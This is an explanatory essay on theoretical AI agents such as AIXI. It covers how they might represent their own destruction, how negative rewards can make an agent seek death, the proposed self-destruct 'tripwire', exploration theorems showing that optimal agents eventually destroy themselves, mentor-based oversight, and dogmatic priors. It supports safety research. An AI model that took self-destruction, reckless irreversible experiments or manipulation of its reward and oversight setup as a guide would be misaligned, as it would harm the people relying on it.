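Reflective AIXI and the agents derived from it still assume unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter call this a serious limitation and say it is unclear how reflective AIXI would treat recursive self-improvement. An agent that can compute everything it needs has no use for a faster processor, a calculator or a notepad.

Wyeth worries that a theory of unbounded embedded agents could be a "theory of nothing", because every agent inside a computationally bounded universe is itself bounded. One could study what happens as computing power grows without limit, but the results may depend on whether the agent's computing power grows faster than its environment's. But he thinks some problems of embeddedness have little to do with limited computation. His example is an environment that corrupts the agent's source code, which is the part of the problem the anvil represents.

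## Whether AIXI can represent its own death

The agents described above can foresee their own destruction because researchers redefined what they predict. AIXI may be able to do so without this change. Bensinger considered adding programs that halt to AIXI's hypothesis class, but doubted that they would get enough weight to matter. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) note that the class already contains programs that stop producing percepts. Such programs leave some probability unassigned, which they interpret as AIXI's estimate of its own chance of dying.

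### When no percept arrives

The technical name for this unassigned probability is the semimeasure loss. For a hypothesis $\nu$, a history $h_{<t}$ and an action $a_t$, the loss is

$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

Martin and colleagues count an agent as dead when it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. They connect death with the loss through the definition of a policy. After the first step, a policy needs a history that ends in a percept to return an action, so if the percept never comes, the agent cannot act again. The loss can vary with the history and the action, so a hypothesis can describe a world where a mountain path kills the agent 1 per cent of the time and everywhere else is safe.

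Another way to model death is as a trap, where the environment sends a special death percept and repeats it for ever, whatever the agent does. This model needs a reward for being dead. Martin and colleagues prove that with a reward of 0, the trap is equivalent to the missing probability. They add the death percept to an environment and give it exactly the probability that was missing. Every policy has the same value as before, because the added histories contribute only terms multiplied by 0. AIXI therefore behaves as though it would receive a reward of 0 at every step after death, although its definition doesn't specify that reward.

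Xia proposes almost exactly this repair in *The Problem with AIXI*, where a third output symbol stands for death and no other symbol may follow it. By the equivalence theorem, the new symbol would make no difference to a value-maximising agent whose hypotheses can already stop. Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent can reason well about death without explicitly representing it.

The theorem depends on how one adds up the rewards. Leike and Hutter had shown that the original definition of value, the one with a limit, counts rewards only in histories that never end. In their example, one action pays 1, after which the environment stops. The other pays a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ and the environment continues for ever without further reward. The original definition selects the tiny reward, because it gives no credit for a reward followed by death. Their alternative credits each reward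 as it arrives:

$$W = \frac{\gamma_t\,\bar r_t + \gamma_{t+1}\,\bar r_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+2}\,\bar r_{t+2} + \cdots}{\Gamma_t}$$

Here $\bar r_k$ is the expected reward at step $k$, and histories that end before step $k$ contribute 0 to it.

The difference can be large. If a robot earns 0.5 per step for up to 100 steps and has a 1 per cent chance of dying at each step, before that step's reward arrives, its expected reward is about 31 when each reward counts as it arrives and about 18 when only lives that last all 100 steps count. Hutter's one-line formula also gives 18, because its last sum includes only programs that produce percepts up to step $m$. Martin and colleagues use the version that credits each reward. Leike and Hutter preferred that version because it makes AIXI easier to approximate, and they declined to debate whether real environments can end.

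### Why the reward range matters

Martin and colleagues first consider an agent that knows its environment and only has to plan. Death is worth exactly 0 to this agent. If no reward can be negative and some available action is worth more than 0, the agent will never choose certain immediate death. If every reward is negative, dying is worth more than surviving, so the agent takes a deadly action as soon as one is available.

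This is unusual for reinforcement learning, where adding the same number to every reward normally changes every policy's value equally, so the agent's choices stay the same. Here it changes the value of everything except death, which stays at 0.

Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment from *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* shows the effect when death is only a risk. The agent has a safe action that always pays 1 and a risky one that pays 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The discount factor is $2^{-t}$. Repeating the safe action is worth

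$$1 \cdot \left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \cdots\right) = 1$$

Repeating the risky action means that the agent receives the reward at step $t$ only with probability $2^{-t}$, so the policy is worth

$$2 \cdot \left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{64} + \cdots\right) = \tfrac23$$

and the agent plays safe. Now subtract 3 from every reward, so that the safe action pays −2 and the risky one −1. The same sums give −2 for the safe action and −1/3 for the risky one, and the agent takes the risk. Part of the gain comes from the milder penalty at each step, but most of it comes from the chance that the penalties will stop.

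An agent can therefore expect death correctly and still drop the anvil. This affects the proposal to protect AIXI by punishing it, because if trainers use negative rewards as punishments and AIXI comes to expect a negative total, a hypothesis in which the anvil ends all rewards gives it a reason to drop the anvil. Designers can avoid the problem by keeping all rewards between 0 and 1 and using smaller positive rewards as punishments. Trained agents that can end an episode early have a similar incentive when every further step lowers their total reward.

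Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a "tripwire", giving an AI a reason to destroy itself once it became capable of doing so, before it could improve itself into a superintelligence. Unlike other proposed tripwires, this one doesn't require designers to specify a condition that the AI must not violate, which a clever system might find a way round. Martin and colleagues call the proposal tentative, and acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous and that giving it a reasonably safe way to die would be a serious design problem.

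### What an agent learns by surviving

AIXI does not know its environment, so it has to estimate its chance of dying. Its experience is a one-sided sample, because it observes only the occasions on which it survived.

To study the effect, Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment $\mu$ with a safe twin $\mu_{\text{norm}}$. The twin predicts the same percepts in the same proportions, but normalisation has scaled up their probabilities so that none is missing. After each survived step, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of the risky world, relative to its twin, by the chance of survival:

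$$\frac{w_\mu(h_{1:t})}{w_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}(h_{1:t})} = \bigl(1 - L_\mu(h_{<t}a_t)\bigr)\, \frac{w_\mu(h_{<t})}{w_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}(h_{<t})}$$

This ratio can never rise, because only the agent's own death would be evidence for the risky world over its twin, and the agent cannot learn from that. If the true risk of death is 1 per cent per step, the ratio falls to 0.37 of its starting value after 100 survived steps and to 0.007 after 500.

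The update is sound Bayesian reasoning. If 1,000 agents start in the risky world and 1,000 in the safe one, about 7 of the first group and all of the second are still alive after 500 steps, so a survivor who knows only that it has survived should think the safe world far more likely. But the survivors in the risky world are all wrong, and each still faces a 1 per cent chance of death at the next step.

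The error can change what an agent does. Suppose a robot can reach a reward of 50 by passing under a badly secured anvil, which will kill it 1 per cent of the time. The risk lowers its expected reward by 0.5, so a detour that lowers it by only 0.2 is worth taking. If the robot initially gives equal weight to the risky world and an otherwise identical safe one, it estimates the loss from the risk at 0.25 and takes the detour. But if it has already survived 100 passes under the anvil because it had no other route, the probability it gives the risky world has fallen to 27 per cent. It then estimates the loss at about 0.13 and goes under the anvil.

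Martin and colleagues also prove that in a computable risky environment, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying approaches zero along the sequence of actions it takes. At a constant risk of 1 per cent, hardly any agent would live long enough to approach that limit, so the gradual loss of caution over an ordinary lifetime is more relevant to a physical machine.

None of this happens with a danger the agent has always avoided. In the paper's example, one action is perfectly safe and the other, jumping off a cliff, is certain death. If AIXI never jumps, its observations fit the world where jumping is deadly exactly as well as an otherwise identical world where jumping is safe, so the relative weights of the two worlds don't change. AIXI can become certain that it will live for ever if it keeps avoiding the jump, and still believe that jumping would kill it.

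The same applies to an anvil that AIXI has never dropped. If two hypotheses differ only in whether dropping the anvil would end AIXI's percepts, their relative probability stays the same however long AIXI lives without dropping it. Bensinger likewise observes that a halting program and its non-halting rival keep the same ratio until the impact. The 2016 theorems describe how AIXI acts on its estimate of death and how survival changes that estimate, but they do not establish whether the estimate is high enough to begin with.

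### Missing probability as ignorance

In December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter questioned whether the missing probability has anything to do with death. They suggest that a program that stops producing percepts can be described as having stopped making predictions, in which case the missing probability would measure AIXI's ignorance. They write that they know of no strong arguments that it tends to coincide with a chance of death, although Hutter had co-written the 2016 paper. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which Hutter also co-wrote, interprets the missing probability literally, as the chance that the sequence ends at that point.

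Formally, the ignorance reading replaces each semimeasure with a "credal set", which contains every ordinary probability distribution that can be made by sharing out the missing probability. If a hypothesis gives two percepts probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the set includes every distribution in which the first percept has a probability between 0.5 and 0.7. If the first percept gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, the expected reward is also between 0.5 and 0.7. Wyeth and Hutter examine a cautious rule, the Choquet integral, that uses the lowest expected reward across the set, which here is 0.5. In his informal account of the research, *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, Wyeth pictures an opponent called Murphy who can put the missing probability wherever it does the most harm.

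If rewards are never negative and 0 is among them, this rule gives the same values as the death reading, because the worst Murphy can do after a program stops producing output is to give a reward of 0 forever, which is also the value of death. With any other set of rewards, the results can differ. In the perilous environment, the only rewards are 1 and 2, so Murphy has to give at least 1 at every step. Under the risky policy, this guaranteed reward is worth 1 in total, and the extra 1 at each step before the break adds 1/3. The risky policy is therefore worth 4/3, while the safe policy is worth 1.

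A third option, normalisation, ignores programs that make no prediction and scales up the weights of the others. In the perilous environment, this leaves the danger out of the agent's calculation, so the risky action appears to give a reward of 2 at every step. The table compares the treatments before and after 3 is subtracted from every reward. In every row, the safe action is worth 1 before the subtraction and −2 after it.

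| Treatment of missing probability | Risky action with rewards of 1 and 2 | Risky action with rewards of −2 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 from then on | 2/3: plays safe | −1/3: takes the risk |
| Worst possible reward, if the environment's two rewards are the only ones | 4/3: takes the risk | −5/3: takes the risk |
| Worst possible reward, if a lower one (0 or −3) is also possible | 2/3: plays safe | −7/3: plays safe |
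| Normalisation | 2: takes the risk | −1: takes the risk |

The subtraction reverses the choice only under the death reading. An agent that assumes the worst is therefore not especially drawn to death when its rewards are negative, and the tripwire would not work on it. Its choices depend on which rewards its designers list as possible, even if the environment never gives some of them.

Several arguments support reading the missing probability as ignorance. Most results about AIXI assume that the true environment never ends, and only the agent's beliefs allow for an ending. Any real approximation of AIXI would also have missing probability from programs that had not finished computing their next output, which would reflect a lack of processor time rather than a risk of death. Wyeth adds that normalisation makes sense if the missing probability is unallocated, and he knows of no other good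 intuitive explanation for why normalised predictors succeed on partly adversarial sequences where unnormalised ones fail. The same result restored joint AIXI's ability to predict its percepts.

Neither alternative is established. Wyeth sees no obvious philosophical reason to assume the worst about what one cannot predict. One reader replied that AIXI cannot control events it knows nothing about, so it should expect them to turn out worse than the ones it can control. Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and suggest looking for a better justified form of normalisation. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the paper, Wyeth says only that he does not think anyone has sufficiently justified the death interpretation.

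The choice between these readings can determine whether AIXI drops the anvil. Suppose its best hypothesis about the anvil is a program that stops producing output after the impact. If rewards are non-negative and can be 0, both the death reading and the cautious rule make the drop unattractive. Normalisation discards that program and relies on those that still make predictions, so the earlier comparison of 50 with 55 would favour dropping the anvil no matter how much weight the discarded program had.

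### Connecting the end of percepts with the hardware

AIXI can consider hypotheses in which its percepts end and still not expect them to end when an anvil falls. Bensinger compares predicting a halt after a lifetime of 0s and 1s to predicting that the word "PINEAPPLE" will follow the numbers 6, 4, 2. AIXI looks for programs that produce its percepts, but in his view death would be a simple hypothesis only for an agent that tries to work out what sort of world contains processes like itself.

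Xia also suggests that programmers could make the connection more directly by deleting every hypothesis in which good rewards continue after a sign of imminent death. Bensinger replies that the programmers would have to list in advance every sequence of camera images that might come just before a fatal accident. A special death output has the same limitation, because it gives AIXI a way to express death but no information about what causes it.

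Wyeth doubts that the missing probability is naturally concentrated on fatal events. A program can stop at any point that takes few bits to describe. The destruction of the machine may be such a point, since it can happen only once and is therefore fairly easy to pick out. But step 1,048,576, which is 2 to the power of 20, is also easy to describe, and nothing dangerous need happen then. Wyeth calls the death interpretation "flawed in both directions" because AIXI's probability of an ending would rise at many harmless moments, and because AIXI might expect the destruction of its machine and still expect more percepts.

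A footnote to his post bears on Bensinger's argument about program length. A short program can behave normally until some easily described event and then give the worst possible percepts for ever, and an equally simple one can switch to the best possible percepts instead. If the event is the anvil falling, AIXI has some hypotheses in which disaster follows and others in which paradise does, and both kinds need an extra rule.

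If those two rules have the same length, the decision depends on how well the agent is already doing. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and 100 steps remain. A robot that earns 0.9 per step can gain at most 10 from paradise and lose 90 from disaster, so it leaves the anvil alone. A robot that earns 0.1 per step could gain 90 and lose 10, so it drops the anvil. This suggests that a successful AIXI would be more careful than a failing one, but for the wrong reason, since it would reason the same way about dropping a feather.

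Brief power cuts might teach AIXI how its experience depends on its hardware. A commenter on Bensinger's essay imagined using them to teach AIXI that when its voltage fails, time jumps forward until somebody restores the supply. The commenter expected AIXI to conclude that if the machine were destroyed, nobody would restore the voltage before the universe ended.

If engineers switch a robot off for an hour, its first percept after they switch it back on shows that the clock has jumped forward an hour. A program that simulates the room and outputs a camera image every second, with or without power, would have predicted 3,600 black images, so the evidence rules it out. A program that outputs an image only when the powered camera sends one predicts the jump correctly. If an anvil crushes the robot, this program continues to simulate the room but never outputs another percept. It predicts that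 percepts will end without needing a special rule for death, while a rival program in which the images resume after the impact needs an exception.

Bensinger could object that AIXI may expect to wake again, as it has after every power cut so far. A program that predicts waking again still has to specify what a crushed camera will send, but nobody has calculated whether that would make it longer than its rival. The lesson is also useful only if AIXI treats silence as a bad outcome. Under normalisation, AIXI would learn the right program but ignore that program's silence about the anvil.

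Even this program would not give AIXI everything Bensinger wants. In a comment below his essay, he describes a halting program as a prediction that everything ends, whereas a person can picture the world going on without them. The statistician who had disputed his claims about program length replied that AIXI's programs simulate whole universes, which can include times when the agent is gone. The power-cut program does this, because its simulated room is still there after the robot has been crushed. AIXI has no use for this information, since only rewards it receives count towards its value, but an agent that wanted a dam to hold after its own destruction would need it.

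### Damage that leaves the agent running

If an anvil destroys a robot's arms but leaves its camera and computer intact, percepts continue and there is no semimeasure loss, however serious the damage. Wyeth presumes that AIXI would expect its actions to have no further effect once its actuators were gone, and could therefore avoid the accident without any notion of death. He says he often pictures the time after his own death similarly, as blackness or as watching the world without being able to act in it. If AIXI predicted something like this for the time after its hardware was destroyed, he would find it hard to call the prediction a mistake.

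Bensinger is less optimistic, because he thinks AIXI might still expect to influence the world by some other route once its body was gone.

For an agent with non-negative rewards, the equivalence theorem makes part of this disagreement unimportant. A future of black images with a reward of 0 at every step has the same value as no future at all. AIXI would avoid the anvil whichever of these it expected, so its designers would not have to settle what the missing probability means. They would still have to make sure that AIXI expected its rewards to fall to 0, and that expectation depends on what it has learned about its body.

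Damage to the processor or memory is different, because AIXI's calculation continues to assume the best possible actions. Suppose a robot has 100 steps left and earns 0.5 per step if it leaves the anvil alone, for a total of 50. Letting the anvil hit it pays 10 at once. The blow has a 10 per cent chance of ending its percepts immediately afterwards, and AIXI knows this exactly. Otherwise, the robot survives with a damaged processor and earns only 0.1 per step because it chooses badly. If AIXI has no hypothesis that imitates this damage from outside, it values the blow at

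$$10 + 0.9 \times 99 \times 0.5 = 54.55$$

and accepts it. The true value is

$$10 + 0.9 \times 99 \times 0.1 = 18.91$$

AIXI estimates its chance of death perfectly and still makes a disastrous choice. A damaged agent, unlike a dead one, continues to receive percepts, so hardened AIXI could learn from a minor injury before it suffered a serious one, as long as the minor injury left its memory intact.

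## Whether exploration destroys agents with or without dualism

In Yudkowsky's original comment, AIXI drops the anvil "just to see what happens". A curious agent might do this even if it knew that the anvil could crush its processor. The danger would then come from exploration, which means trying actions in order to learn from them, and removing AIXI's dualism would not help. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that a family of exploring agents faces this danger. AIXI does not belong to that family, so the theorem does not show that exploration would lead AIXI to destroy itself.

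### Traps and second chances

A trap is a situation that no later action can undo. For example, a robot that falls down a lift shaft and breaks cannot climb out. Most reinforcement-learning theory excludes traps by assumption. Some theorems require the environment to be ergodic, meaning that a suitable policy can get from any state to any other. Others assume that the agent restarts after each episode, as in a video game. An algorithm can then try everything, because it can make up for any early mistake later. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) observes that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or not, that no single mistake is too harmful.

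Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) show this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and the agent cannot know in advance which is which. It can only guess, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

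Yudkowsky complained that AIXI's mathematics assumes an agent can always recover what it has lost. This describes the standard algorithms better than AIXI, whose hypothesis class includes environments with traps, and even one that gives a reward of 0 forever whatever the agent does. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) mentions Hutter's proof that a Bayesian agent eventually acts optimally if all its hypotheses are ergodic and it becomes ever more far-sighted. Mistakes must be recoverable for that proof to work, but the only thing AIXI's definition assumes the agent can never lose is its own policy.

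### Optimal in the long run

A learner that starts out ignorant cannot act optimally from the first step, so theorists often ask only that it does so eventually. As before, $V^\pi_\nu$ is the value of the policy $\pi$ in the environment $\nu$, here measured from the history $h_{<t}$ on and with rewards between 0 and 1. Let $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the highest value that any policy could have from the same point. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment $\nu$,

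$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\bigl[V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\bigr] = 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if only the average gap has to vanish:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t}\bigl[V^*_\nu(h_{<k}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<k})\bigr] = 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

A weakly optimal agent may go on making bad mistakes for ever, provided they become rare enough.

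Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy that starts from the agent's present situation, however it got there. A broken robot at the bottom of the lift shaft therefore counts as optimal, because even the best policy would earn nothing from there. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent could satisfy the weak definition by deliberately entering traps. Plaut and colleagues reject this standard for dangerous settings, because an agent that has walked into Hell would still meet it.

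The standard is lenient about past disasters but requires a great deal of exploration, and AIXI does not explore enough to meet it. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presented Inq, the first agent that meets the strong version. Inq decides at random when to explore, and is more likely to do so the more it expects to learn. The randomness is necessary because no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal. A random policy can explore infinitely often even as its chance of exploring shrinks towards zero, for example if that chance is $1/t$ at step $t$.

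### Why such an agent tries everything

The theorem about destruction rests on one assumption about the true environment $\mu$, called No Heaven. The agent's expected future reward must not approach the maximum:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) < 1 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

The world may still give the maximum reward now and then, but not almost all the time. Cohen and colleagues prove that in such a world, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent. The paper's title refers to the case where the event is the agent's own destruction.

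The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent never drops the anvil, although one is always within reach. Some computable environment matches the real world exactly until the first drop and gives the maximum reward forever afterwards. The agent's experience is the same in both worlds, so it behaves the same in both. In the second world, dropping the anvil has a value of 1 at every moment, while the value of the agent's own behaviour stays clearly below 1. This lasting gap contradicts asymptotic optimality, so the agent must drop the anvil at least once. If it survives, the same argument applies to a world that gives the maximum reward only after the second drop, or the thousandth. It also applies to any longer sequence of actions that a program can specify.

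An agent that keeps trying everything will keep trying things that could destroy it. If each attempt has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows. If the risk is one in ten per attempt, about 0.5 per cent of agents survive 50 attempts.

The agent may think a paradise under the anvil is absurdly unlikely, but it can't neglect the possibility, because its guarantee has to cover every computable environment. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp, an older agent that satisfies the weak definition, has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. This could happen even if its beliefs about anvils were entirely correct.

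The other possible outcome, incapacitation, means that from some point on the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself with even a small fixed probability, perhaps because it has been locked in a padded room. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its freedom to reach that state, since even a pen gives a person the means of killing himself. The term fits less well for a chess program, which cannot destroy itself even when it is working normally. They prove slightly less for weakly optimal agents, which may continue to have opportunities for self-destruction, but not at a positive long-run frequency.

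They deliberately leave "destruction" undefined. It could mean that every later reward is 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect its percepts, but either definition might misclassify an agent that had arranged for a copy of itself to carry on elsewhere. The theorem holds whichever definition is used.

It also doesn't specify when the agent would be destroyed, and a physical machine might wear out long before then. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, his forum post about the paper, Cohen advises, "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." A reader objected in the comments that he didn't need such exhaustive exploration because he knew the laws of physics would not change tomorrow. Cohen accepted that one can be fairly sure of that, but replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

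The proof does not depend on what the agent believes about its hardware, so a better self-model would not protect this kind of agent. Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI can learn that it is embedded. But under the assumption Wyeth used to show that it learns the values of all its actions, it too would eventually drop an anvil on itself if one were within reach.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that never explores on its own initiative. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its beliefs, as AIXI does. Now and then it hands control to a mentor, who might be a person, and learns from what follows. The probability of a handover depends on how much Mentee expects to learn from it, both about the environment and about how the mentor acts. Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only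 a finite amount to learn, and the probability of a handover falls towards zero.

If $\pi^M$ is Mentee's policy and $\pi^h$ the mentor's, the guarantee is that the probability of a handover tends to zero and that

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\bigl[V^{\pi^M}_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi^h}_\mu(h_{<t})\bigr] \ge 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

As long as its horizon does not keep lengthening, Mentee does at least as well in the long run as its mentor would from the same position, and it may do better. The mentor can be mediocre but must avoid traps.

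The three researchers tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid against Inq, BayesExp and an agent that uses Thompson sampling, which repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true. Some squares, all at least five moves from the start, held a dispenser that gave a reward of 1 with 75 per cent probability. Each square had a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. The other three agents explored until they fell into traps. On average over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward than those agents and its mentor, and it handed over control on 6.7 per cent of steps.

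Those agents had the right hypotheses. Each began by treating every square as equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap, so they fell into traps although they knew that traps existed. This makes the experiment good evidence that exploration is dangerous even without dualism. It is weaker evidence about AIXI, because Cohen and colleagues did not include AIXI and their agents planned only six steps ahead in a very small grid world.

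Mentee would not solve the anvil problem by itself either. A sensible mentor never drops an anvil on the robot, so Mentee never sees the result. When Mentee is back in control, it relies on its prior, and it will drop the anvil if the prior makes that look attractive. Cohen and colleagues say that Mentee could generalise badly and destroy itself while exploiting what it has learned. They would prefer a mentor who vetoes dangerous actions as they arise, but they doubt that anyone could recognise them all in a complex environment.

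### Newer results without resets

Mentee's guarantee still compares policies from wherever the agent has ended up. Plaut and colleagues use a stricter measure, the difference between the total reward the agent collects and the total the mentor would have collected from the same start. By this measure, an agent that falls into Hell early keeps falling further behind the mentor. They prove that for an agent that can ask a mentor for help, the average loss per step and the rate of requests can both approach zero as the time horizon grows, even though the agent never restarts, some of its mistakes may be permanent, and it may never see the same state twice. The agent asks for help when a situation is unlike any it has met, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones.

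The drawback is slow learning. For states described by $n$ numbers, the bound on the total loss over $T$ steps grows as $T$ to the power $(2n+1)/(2n+2)$. With ten numbers, halving the bound on the average loss takes about four million times as many steps.

An agent without a mentor may still have the option of doing nothing. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can either follow an existing policy, whose losses have no limit, or abstain for a reward of 0. They assume that similar situations give similar rewards and that the policy works well in familiar ones. Under these assumptions, an agent that acts on its first step without checking how unfamiliar the situation is can have an infinite expected loss. A cautious agent can learn if the situations come from one fixed distribution. But if every situation is far from the familiar ones, the agent cannot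 safely find out anything, and no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss tends to zero.

Leaving an anvil on the floor is a safe default of this kind, but an autopilot in mid-air has no such default. Another approach is to learn what is safe before exploring. In the experiments of *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), a safety policy trained in advance prevented most accidents, and the rest happened mainly in regions where it had too little training. All these methods bring in knowledge of danger from outside, through a mentor, a safe default or earlier training, and none of them deals with damage to the agent's own processor.

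### When AIXI stops exploring

AIXI explores only when it expects the information to gain it more reward than it gives up by exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified Bayesian agent that has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 up to some unknown step and 1 at every step from then on, but there is a 50 per cent chance that it always gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for ignoring it, so the agent explores early on. If it tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that this action never gives a reward rises to about 99 per cent. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent returns to the first action for good, although the second might start giving rewards at any moment.

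An asymptotically optimal agent would have to keep trying the second lever for ever. AIXI may stop, so the theorem does not cover it, and Cohen and colleagues call stopping reasonable. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, although it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful.

In the lever example, an agent loses one step's reward when a try fails. If an experiment kills it, it loses all future reward and cannot use what it learns. An AIXI agent that expects the anvil to kill it therefore has even less reason to test it. A reader of Cohen's post asked why the paper did not simply recommend Bayes-optimal agents such as AIXI. Cohen answered that one can say little about how much such an agent will explore, because "it all depends on its prior".

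### A prior that can prevent or cause the drop

Leike and Hutter had shown how far this dependence goes. The measure of simplicity behind AIXI's prior depends on the choice of a universal computer, in effect a programming language, and an unlucky choice can make almost any behaviour optimal. Their main example is the "dogmatic prior". Take an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$, any computable policy $\pi$ and a small number $\varepsilon$. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, and pays 0 for ever once it does anything else. The new mixture is

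$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

As long as AIXI follows $\pi$, the two parts predict the same percepts, so no experience can shift their relative weights. AIXI therefore keeps giving $\nu$ a probability of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, it remains about 99 per cent sure that disobedience leads to hell. Any departure from $\pi$ is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, so AIXI follows $\pi$ as long as it expects $\pi$ to earn more than $\varepsilon$.

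If $\pi$ is to sort parcels and never touch the anvil, this AIXI leaves the anvil alone without knowing anything about its hardware. If $\pi$ is to sort parcels for 99 steps and then drop the anvil, AIXI drops it at step 100, even if AIXI is almost certain that the anvil will destroy it. Suppose that the drop is worth only 0.001 under $\xi$, because survival is so unlikely. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0005, every alternative is worth less than that, so dropping the anvil is the better choice.

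Leike and Hutter call the universal computers behind such priors unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is that any two natural computers should be able to imitate each other with short programs. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the dogmatic computer needs at most 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The extra length needed in the other direction depends largely on how complicated $\pi$ is, and "never touch the anvil" is simple. The simplest dogmas would therefore be hard to exclude this way.

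The theorem proves that such priors exist, not that a sensible designer would choose one. Still, it shows that being AIXI does not by itself determine whether an agent drops the anvil. Leike and Hutter add that Bayesian reinforcement learners in general are susceptible to dogmatic priors, so an agent with a better class of hypotheses could have the same problem.

### The anvil with correct beliefs about the hardware

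The earlier example of a robot with 100 steps left, whose ordinary pay is worth 50 in total, also separates the effect of exploration from that of dualism. Suppose the robot gives a probability $q$ to the idea that dropping the anvil on itself will double its pay to 1 per step, starting at once. If it correctly believes that the anvil will otherwise kill it, it refrains unless $q$ is above 50 per cent. If it wrongly believes that at worst it will lose one step's pay, the drop is worth

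$$100q + 49.5\,(1-q)$$

which is more than 50 once $q$ exceeds about 1 per cent. An asymptotically optimal agent has no threshold at all. It will drop the anvil sooner or later at any value of $q$, if it keeps getting the chance.

Dualism can therefore make a fatal experiment look nearly harmless to AIXI, if nothing else in its hypotheses makes up for the mistake. If AIXI gave enough weight to correct beliefs about its hardware, it would avoid that mistake, and most of the reason to expect it to drop an anvil on itself out of curiosity would disappear. The only part of Yudkowsky's claim left would be a risk that every agent acting under uncertainty faces. AIXI might overestimate the chance of a paradise under the anvil, or have so little reward left to lose that a long shot is worth taking. In a world without a heaven, Inq and BayesExp would still drop the anvil "sooner or later", as Yudkowsky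 put it, unless they lost access to anvils first.

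## Whether human experience shows dualism to be harmless

Hutter defends AIXI partly by comparing it with people. As Wyeth reports the argument, dualism need not be fatal, since people believed in an immaterial soul for much of history and generally came to no harm by it. If being wrong about how the mind relates to the body were enough to make an agent destroy itself, few of those people would have survived to have children.

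Others have defended AIXI in a similar way. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* argued that humans grasp death no more deeply than AIXI does. In the commenter's view, small children who underestimate a danger and adults who expect an afterlife are doing the equivalent of dropping anvils on their own heads. One of the anonymous AIXI specialists who replied to Bensinger said that any learner, including a person, may not know that an act is harmful until trying it, and that people probably cannot fully understand their own minds either.

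The comparison with human dualists proves that an agent can hold dualist beliefs and stay alive. It supports AIXI only if AIXI also has whatever kept those people alive, or if engineers can supply it. Two readers who replied to Wyeth's 2024 analysis thought people survived largely because of pain.

### People who cannot feel pain

The first reader pointed out that people feel pain when they damage their bodies, whatever they believe about souls, and so have a strong instinct to avoid damage. The second reader argued that anyone who cites humans as proof that an agent doesn't need a hard-wired penalty for bodily harm must first show that humans manage without pain, and thought that they don't. Some people who cannot feel pain have blinded themselves by poking an eye to see how others would react. Some have died jumping off a roof to impress their friends, and others have walked on damaged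 feet until the sores turned septic and they lost their legs.

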